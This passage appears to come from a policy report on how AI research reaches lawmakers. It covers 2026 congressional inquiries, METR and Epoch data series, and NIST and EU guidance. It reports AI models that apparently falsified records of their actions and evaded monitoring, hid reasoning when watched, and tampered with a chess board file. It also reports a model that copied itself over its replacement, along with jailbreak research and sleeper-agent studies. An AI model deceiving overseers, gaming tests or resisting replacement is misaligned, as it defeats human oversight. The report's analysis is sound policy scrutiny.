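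### What members of Congress asked for

On 31 July, the leaders of a House subcommittee, from both parties, wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 questions, and 22 of those Democrats sent Anthropic 17. They asked both companies to publish their logs. The footnotes in these two letters cite four company statements and four news stories. Rozen (2026) noted that the lawmakers also relied on a Reuters report about monitoring systems that had been disconnected in earlier tests.

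Anthropic attributed its incidents to faults in the testing set-up, saying that the models had wrongly believed the internet they could reach was simulated. In a letter, members of Congress noted that the published support for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had checked the belief in any other way, such as by rerunning the tests under different conditions. A peer reviewer might ask the same question, whereas in the hearings of 2023 to 2025 members had mostly asked about money and motives.

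Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later, but neither released its logs. Casar wrote back that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but given very few of the results. Anthropic had also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, which he called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. In his reply to OpenAI, Casar (2026) listed nine matters the company had not addressed, including whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

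SB 53 might not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report their incidents. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident could arguably qualify, because the outside reviewers found that its models had tried to falsify records of their actions. It would be harder to argue that Anthropic's qualifies if its models sincerely thought they were in a simulation.

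Casar had a strong case for access to the logs but a weaker one for publishing them in full, since records of a break-in may contain other people's data or help someone repeat the attack. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The agencies could then check the company's account independently without making the records public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study the training data, as well as see the logs.

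In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) used OpenAI's own disclosures to criticise the company. Six days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a new model it described as "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released the model weeks after failing to notice what its models were doing. His six footnotes cite METR's report, a *New York Times* story, a website about the incident, an online discussion thread and two posts on X. These were probably the only sources available so soon after the release, but some of them are much easier to misread than a formal report.

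His letter also shows how a claim can become stronger within a few pages. He first wrote that OpenAI had disclosed "signs" that Astra concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. In a later question, he wrote that OpenAI had "acknowledged" that the model was more prone to attempt to evade monitoring. He also wrote that the company had let the outside reviewers see data from only one week. OpenAI had set a longer period, although nearly all the records the reviewers read came from that week.

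A day later Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside review as incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI's spokesman replied to the senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

### The federal bills

Members of Congress were already working on AI safety bills when the incidents became public. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered one that appeared on 25 June. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had drawn it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Other bills responded more directly to the incidents, such as the one Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack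 by rogue model*.

| Bill | Date in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| House reporting bill | 25 June | Make developers report their frontier models' dangerous capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Require model cards, independent audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Department restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Late July | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm |
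| Bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Announced in September | Ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules |

The sponsors used the disclosures in different ways. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, argued that Congress could not run AI safety "on the honor system". Her bill would keep the developers' own reports and add independent audits. The requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Blumenthal cited the limits on the outside review as a reason to pass his own bill, which would require independent audits.

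Sanders went much further and argued for a pause, saying that the heads of the big AI companies publicly admit that they only partly understand what they are building and are losing control of it. Such statements are good evidence that the companies have a problem, but not that a pause would be better than audits, which depends on how well each would work and what it would cost.

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

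## How do evaluators' data series become policy evidence?

Few legislators have time to read the logs that members of Congress requested after the break-ins of 2026, and a number that an outside organisation keeps up to date is easier for them to use. Two such series often support claims about AI progress: METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train them. METR's growth trend is more reliable than its figure for any one model. Epoch's estimates come with conditions that can be lost before the estimates reach an official document, as seems to have happened with a projection in California's analysis of SB 53.

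### The appeal of the time horizon

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, publishes a "time horizon" for many leading models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. An official who has never heard of a particular benchmark can still understand that models have progressed from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of several hours.

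The series is also fairly current, although METR does not measure every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate. Unlike a score in a system card, the chart shows a trend over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

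*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that the METR chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and Yoshua Bengio. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. A legislator could therefore hear of the same trend from a senator, a prominent scientist and a government-commissioned report, and mistake one set of measurements for three independent ones.

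### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

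METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

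Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the relationship between its success rate and the logarithm of human time. On this curve, the chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

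Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon and a typical curve would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and about 36% of two-hour tasks.

Finally, they plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

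A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR notes that when AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

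### The November 2026 figures

An official might quote three figures from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, it puts the time horizon at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. It also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

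These figures are slightly inconsistent. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since March 2025, it would now be about 47 hours.

Both figures could be right. A published doubling time normally comes from a line fitted through many models, whereas the 4.2-month figure depends on only two points, so one unusual model at either end would change it. The line may also cover a different period. Rounding also affects the result. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and using that as the starting value shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months.

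The tasks have also changed. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI models were the same. Some of the difference between 4.2 and 3.6 months could come from comparing an old measurement with one on newer tasks.

The choice of doubling time matters most in forecasts. Over one more year, the length of task that the model completes half the time would grow from 27 hours to about 270 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or to about 195 if it doubles every 4.2 months. An official who quotes only the doubling time leaves out whether models now do tasks that take minutes or weeks, while quoting only the 27 hours leaves out how fast that length is growing. Listeners may also not realise that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

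All three figures also leave out work that a computer cannot easily mark. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Criticisms and METR's replies

Many critics point to the small number of long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that human completion times for these tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models had nearly exhausted the old task set. In early March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths,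 so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. It also objects that many of these tasks test skills that developers deliberately train for.

METR has been open about most of these problems. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also tested how much other choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

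| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | About 12 hours |
| Capping the human time for every task at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Using only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

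The third result is counterintuitive, because better performance on short tasks lowers the horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimate for long ones. METR replied that reasonable choices generally give results within the published intervals. They do, but every alternative in the table gives a lower estimate, so 12 hours was probably somewhat too high. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks, and the November update added longer tasks.

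The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would rise, but the doubling time would hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Only about half of the human attempts at METR's longer original tasks succeeded, and counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

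Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question the scale. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that a doubling in one year may represent less progress than a doubling in another, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on the chart. METR had said in March that it had not fully explored statistical models of this kind, but thought them unlikely to take estimates outside the existing intervals.

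Another dispute is over how well the tasks represent ordinary work. METR's testers come to each task with little background, much as a new employee would. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own programming jobs. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback, although they improved at a similar rate on these.

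METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines fields beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential trends in these fields but very different time horizons, so an official cannot apply a software figure to, say, legal or medical work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on another index into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, which may account for some of the gap. His comparison is still a good reason not to treat a horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

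### From Epoch AI's estimate to a California footnote

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used a compute projection to show legislators how quickly AI was growing. They wrote that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much training compute as in 2023, "a figure set to grow to 10,000x by 2030". Their footnote cites pages 16 and 17 of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report.

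The report made that projection conditional on recent trends continuing. The 10,000-fold figure matches a study that Epoch AI, a research group, published on its website in August 2024. Epoch asked whether shortages of electricity, chips or data, or delays in moving data between chips, would stop developers from scaling up. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 in 2023, or 10,000 times less.

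Epoch's conclusion was therefore about what developers could do. Whether they would do it depended on their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The California analysis described it as "set to" happen and mentioned neither this condition nor Epoch. A legislator would reasonably have taken it for a forecast by the international panel.

The two multiples also imply a slowdown, from about 4.6-fold growth a year (100-fold over the three years to 2026) to about 3.2-fold a year (a further 100-fold over the four years to 2030). This is hard to see when the multiples appear side by side.

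Epoch has to estimate training compute because developers often keep it secret. When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch can multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the amount of training data and by six, roughly the number of operations per parameter for each piece of text. Alternatively, it can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. OpenAI published none of these numbers for GPT-4, so Epoch relied on outside reports.

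### Compute and the legal thresholds

Compute estimates matter to lawmakers partly because several laws cover models based on how much compute was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

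At the growth rate the California staff described, training compute would take only about 18 months to rise tenfold, from the European threshold to the American one. A model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would exceed California's threshold by a factor of 20. If developers keep scaling up, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, including some well behind the most capable ones.

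An estimation error that hardly affects the trend can change whether a law appears to cover a model. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 were off by a factor of three, the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the European threshold, or as high as 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above it. The laws depend on the compute a developer actually used, which the developer knows and outsiders usually don't. Estimates like Epoch's are therefore more useful for spotting a company that may have failed to report a model than for proving that it broke the law.

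The California staff misstated the threshold in the earlier bill, SB 1047, as 10<sup>26</sup> operations "per second". That is a speed, but the bill set a total for the whole of training. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so reaching that speed would take 100 billion chips. At full capacity, 100,000 such chips could reach the total in under two weeks. Staff gave the threshold in SB 53 correctly elsewhere in the same analysis.

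### Funding, openness and review

METR relies on donations, and its supporters have included the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. Its research also depends on the companies it evaluates. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. One contributor to the original time horizon paper had moved to Anthropic by the time it was published. METR also works with public bodies that may use its findings, including the European AI Office, to which it gives technical help.

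Epoch has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose links to Anthropic's staff came up at the 2025 House hearing. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch did not disclose this at launch. An official who values independence should know about these ties, though they do not make either organisation's numbers wrong.

Open data offers some protection against bias. METR publishes its analysis code and the raw results behind the time horizon, which let ErnestScribbler, as well as Nguyen and Fithian, test the calculations without its help. But only 34 of the 228 tasks were public in March 2026, and outsiders cannot judge whether the rest are fair. ErnestScribbler also had to ask METR for more data to find out whether stronger testers had tackled the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Epoch's database of models is free to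 download, and readers can see the reasoning behind many of its estimates.

METR's work inside companies is much less open. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, whereas they can check METR's time horizon against the data.

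Some of this work was already in use before it was peer reviewed. The original time horizon paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and later in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The word "Software", which had been added to the title by then, describes the tasks more accurately. The paper's reviewers did not assess the figures that METR has since posted on its website, including those of November 2026. Epoch's early study of compute trends also appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, in 2022, but Epoch's projection to 2030 did not appear at one.

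METR publishes some of its work as "notes", which receive less internal review than its research posts. One note, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), describes a pilot in which people using a newer Claude model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR warns on the page that notes are "unpolished" and may not reflect the views of METR as a whole. A briefing that quoted only the 1.8 figure would omit this warning.

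Other organisations republish these series. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reproduces METR's results, and Stanford University's yearly AI Index report has used Epoch's data on compute. A figure that appears in two places may therefore come from a single measurement.

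## What do agency guidance and codes of practice cite?

Official guidance on AI relies heavily on arXiv papers, often for claims about how models behave. The US government's main guidance on generative AI cites 31 papers only as arXiv copies and 24 as journal or conference papers. The European Union's code of practice has no bibliography, but it recommends some methods that researchers first described in unreviewed documents. A developer who follows the code may be relying on a preprint without seeing one cited.

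### NIST's Generative AI Profile

The US guidance is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests ways for organisations to manage them. It and several related publications were due within 270 days of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

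The profile lists 104 references.

| Type of source | References |
|---|---|
| Papers listed only by their arXiv copies | 31 |
| Journal articles and conference papers | 24 |
| Documents from governments and international bodies | 17 |
| Material from think tanks, universities and non-profits | 9 |
| Pages from companies and a trade association | 8 |
| News stories | 7 |
| Working papers and papers on other repositories | 5 |
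| OpenAI's own documents on GPT-4 | 2 |
| A security researcher's blog | 1 |

Counting the 31 arXiv references as unreviewed overstates how much of the research was unreviewed, because at least ten of those papers had already passed peer review. The ten include a 2019 conference paper on energy use and a 2023 journal article on bias in AI-text detectors. At most about 21 of the 55 papers, or 38%, were therefore unreviewed, which is close to the share Tran and colleagues found in public comments to agencies.

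NIST limited the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative ones. It evidently counted preprints as such evidence. On biological weapons, it wrote that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning an attack. It linked to two studies in support, a report by the think tank RAND and a post by OpenAI. RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave tasks to 100 biologists and students and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive.

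Neither study had appeared in a journal, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. Both studies were also small enough to miss a modest effect, so they don't quite justify the word "minimal", though NIST noted that the conclusion applied to the models available at the time. The same page links the classroom study by Soice and colleagues that California's committee staff later relied on. NIST gave a more balanced account because it cited more studies. Accepting only peer-reviewed work would have excluded both the alarming study and the reassuring ones.

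Peer review did not prevent a much larger error elsewhere in the profile. NIST wrote that training a single large language model could emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. This matches an estimate in the peer-reviewed 2019 energy study by Strubell and colleagues, but that estimate was for an automated search through many model designs, which takes far more computing than training one model. The search had taken place at Google, which had the records. In a 2021 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Google researchers reported that the estimate was about 19 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google.

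### Guidance on misuse

NIST's most detailed guidance on deliberate misuse of AI is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. NIST's US AI Safety Institute wrote it. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and NIST now calls it CAISSI.

Of the draft's 111 endnotes, 32 cite at least one arXiv paper, making 40 citations to 37 papers. Only 13 notes cite a journal article or a conference or workshop paper, and four of those cite the same paper, by Kapoor and colleagues. A fifth note cites that paper as an arXiv preprint, so the same study appears in the notes as both reviewed and unreviewed.

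Several of the preprints support claims about the limits of current knowledge. For example, NIST cited a preprint survey of open problems for its warning that a model's performance on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. It also cited a peer-reviewed paper for the claim that models improve with more data and computing power, and a preprint for the warning that these measures predict capabilities imprecisely. In that preprint, researchers at Epoch AI tried to replicate part of the peer-reviewed paper and found that one of its published formulas fitted the data poorly, which means that this time NIST cited a correction along with the original.

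Two more preprints support the claim that safeguards are "brittle" because models trained to refuse a harmful request often comply if someone rewords it or adds text. In one preprint, Zou and colleagues described how to generate such text automatically and released their code. Other researchers could try the attack themselves, so it is good evidence despite the lack of peer review. The preprint does not show how often real attackers succeed, and NIST acknowledged that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions.

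The appendix on chemical and biological risks depends even more on unreviewed documents. Five consecutive notes cite OpenAI's study, the RAND report, the system card for OpenAI's o1, and web pages on two tests that the US institute helped run. A few notes later, NIST cites a blog post that criticised OpenAI's weapons tests as unclear.

NIST also consulted outsiders on the draft, and the second version incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance on how to carry them out. NIST partly addressed this in the second version by acknowledging in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit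 in Oxford, also commented on the first draft (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), and the second version cites two of the centre's papers. Such comments can catch mistakes, but commenters may also have research or products to promote.

NIST (2026) again drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research for a November 2026 draft on attacks against AI systems. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability people gain from a model.

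### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

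Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and received comments from developers, academics and civil society groups. The process had more than 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards while also chairing the International AI Safety Report. Markus Anderljung, who signed the Oxford centre's comments to NIST, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Agreement between the code, the international report and NIST's guidance is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because some people contributed to more than one of them.

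The chapter's recitals, which explain its principles, refer to the AI Act but do not cite research for each risk, so they do not show why the drafters considered a given risk serious. One recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess.

The code is more specific about the evidence developers must gather. They must collect information that does not depend on their own model, using methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. They must also test the model, and the suggested methods include question sets, attempts to get round its safeguards, and studies of how much it helps people with a task. Developers don't have to submit this work to a journal, but their tests must be valid and reproducible, and in many cases they must bring in independent evaluators. They send the full results to the EU's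 AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### From preprint to legal duty

One method the code suggests is studying "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed this approach to AI safety in an online forum post in 2023. Anthropic's 2024 preprint on sleeper agents, which Jack Clark later cited to Congress, described such models. The method was in the code by July 2025. Developers can use other methods, but the code treats results from model organisms as legitimate evidence about risk.

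A 2024 report by RAND, a think tank, defined five levels of security for protecting AI models from theft. The third level is meant to stop organised criminals and many insiders, and the third draft of the code would have committed signatories to at least that level or an equivalent. The final version describes the attackers to guard against in more general terms. NIST's misuse guidelines also cite the report, but only as voluntary advice.

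Guidance can also define what counts as a risk. NIST limited its misuse guidelines to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. Under this definition, a developer can't call a model dangerous merely because it repeats what is in a textbook. NIST cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues for the idea. That paper appeared on arXiv in March 2024, passed review at a conference that year and was in the guidelines by January 2025.

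State laws can then give the guidance legal force. A Texas AI law passed in 2025 protects some companies from liability if they find a violation through their own internal review and substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile is still voluntary, but a company that ignores it could now lose a defence in court. California's SB 53 is linked more loosely to such guidance, requiring large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. A judge or lawyer applying these laws would read the recommendations and have little reason to look up the papers behind them.

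New research can enter official guidance within months. In March 2026, Princeton researchers sent NIST their recent work on the reliability of AI agents (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). That July, an international network of government testing institutes published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which refers readers to what appears to be the same work, a study by Rabanser and colleagues on testing agents. It lists the study alongside a NIST draft and a METR protocol. Officials new to the subject could easily read this as a list of settled standards, though the NIST document was still a draft when the Princeton researchers commented on it.

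### The institutes' own test reports

Government institutes also produce unreviewed evidence. CAISI measures AI models' general abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and works with other agencies to test for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological skills, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). CAISI has recently evaluated models including the Chinese systems DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

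CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published the results on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One chart gives scores, with 95% confidence intervals, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes did not name the US models, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the comparison. The confidence intervals show how precise the scores are, but they don't measure how well the test represents real hacking.

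NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the Generative AI Profile before publication, and the draft guidelines went out for public comment. The Kimi assessment appeared on NIST's news pages under the title "preliminary". Two government institutes were behind it, which gives some protection against a mistake by either. Outsiders can also check tests of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least on published benchmarks, because anyone with enough hardware can run the models. They could not check the US and UK institutes' 2024 tests of o1 this way, because OpenAI had not yet released the version the institutes examined.

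The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, but sharing it is of limited use when the questions are secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that an evaluation programme NIST launched in 2026 hides its test data so that developers cannot train models on the answers. Reviewers would also have few agreed standards to apply. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge".

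These reports soon become sources for other official documents. NIST's misuse guidelines cite the institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in five endnotes. Politicians may draw broader conclusions than the tests support. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one company's models, and lower scores do not show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a department that promotes American technology, which is relevant when it tests Chinese models.

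### References to research that does not exist

Some official documents have cited studies that do not exist. In May 2025 a White House commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with more than 500 references. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the sources appeared not to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said she had not written a paper that the report attributed to her. The *Washington Post* found traces in some of the report's web addresses that suggested OpenAI's tools had been used. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version.

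German researchers found invented sources in reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in 2025, and the agency acknowledged using AI in preparing them. In 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy after reports that it cited research that did not exist. NIST had listed preprints on this problem in its 2024 profile, including one on legal cases that chatbots make up and one on how badly they cite medical research.

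Relying on an unreviewed paper is a different failure from citing an invented one. An official who cites a preprint can still read it, weigh its methods and find out whether others have criticised it. An invented reference provides no evidence, and its presence suggests that nobody looked it up before publication. The report presented the paper attributed to Keyes as an article in a medical journal, so a rule requiring peer-reviewed sources would not have excluded it, and a count of references by type would have included it among the reviewed research.

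Checking that a source exists takes a minute or two and also catches smaller errors. NIST's profile credits *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to "Stanford, S.", but the paper's first author is Shibani Santurkar, then at Stanford University. The mistake does little harm because the arXiv link beside it leads to the paper.

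## Who brings unreviewed findings to legislators and their staff?

Think tanks, advocacy groups, companies and fellows paid from outside government give legislators much of their information about AI research, usually in shortened form. These groups choose which findings to pass on, and many want a particular law. Public records often name the groups but rarely list the papers they supplied.

### Two findings in a staff memo

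California's analysis of SB 53 gave legislators accounts of two experiments that lacked important details. In the first, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, told AI models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and the program resigned. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a *Time* story about this and wrote that the models had cheated by "hacking the opponent bot", when the models had tampered with the board. The mistake is small, but staff could have caught it by reading Palisade's paper.

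Staff cited the second experiment directly from the preprint by Meinke and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research. They wrote that a model due for replacement had inserted its code where the new version was to go, "suggesting a goal of self-preservation". But Apollo had instructed the model to pursue a goal and had planted files implying that its replacement would pursue a different one. Copying itself was therefore a way to follow its instructions, and the files it copied were dummies. A member who read only the staff analysis might think the model had developed a wish to survive without any prompting.

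Staff did not record who had first told them about either study. They did name the groups promoting the bill.

### Bill sponsors and campaigners

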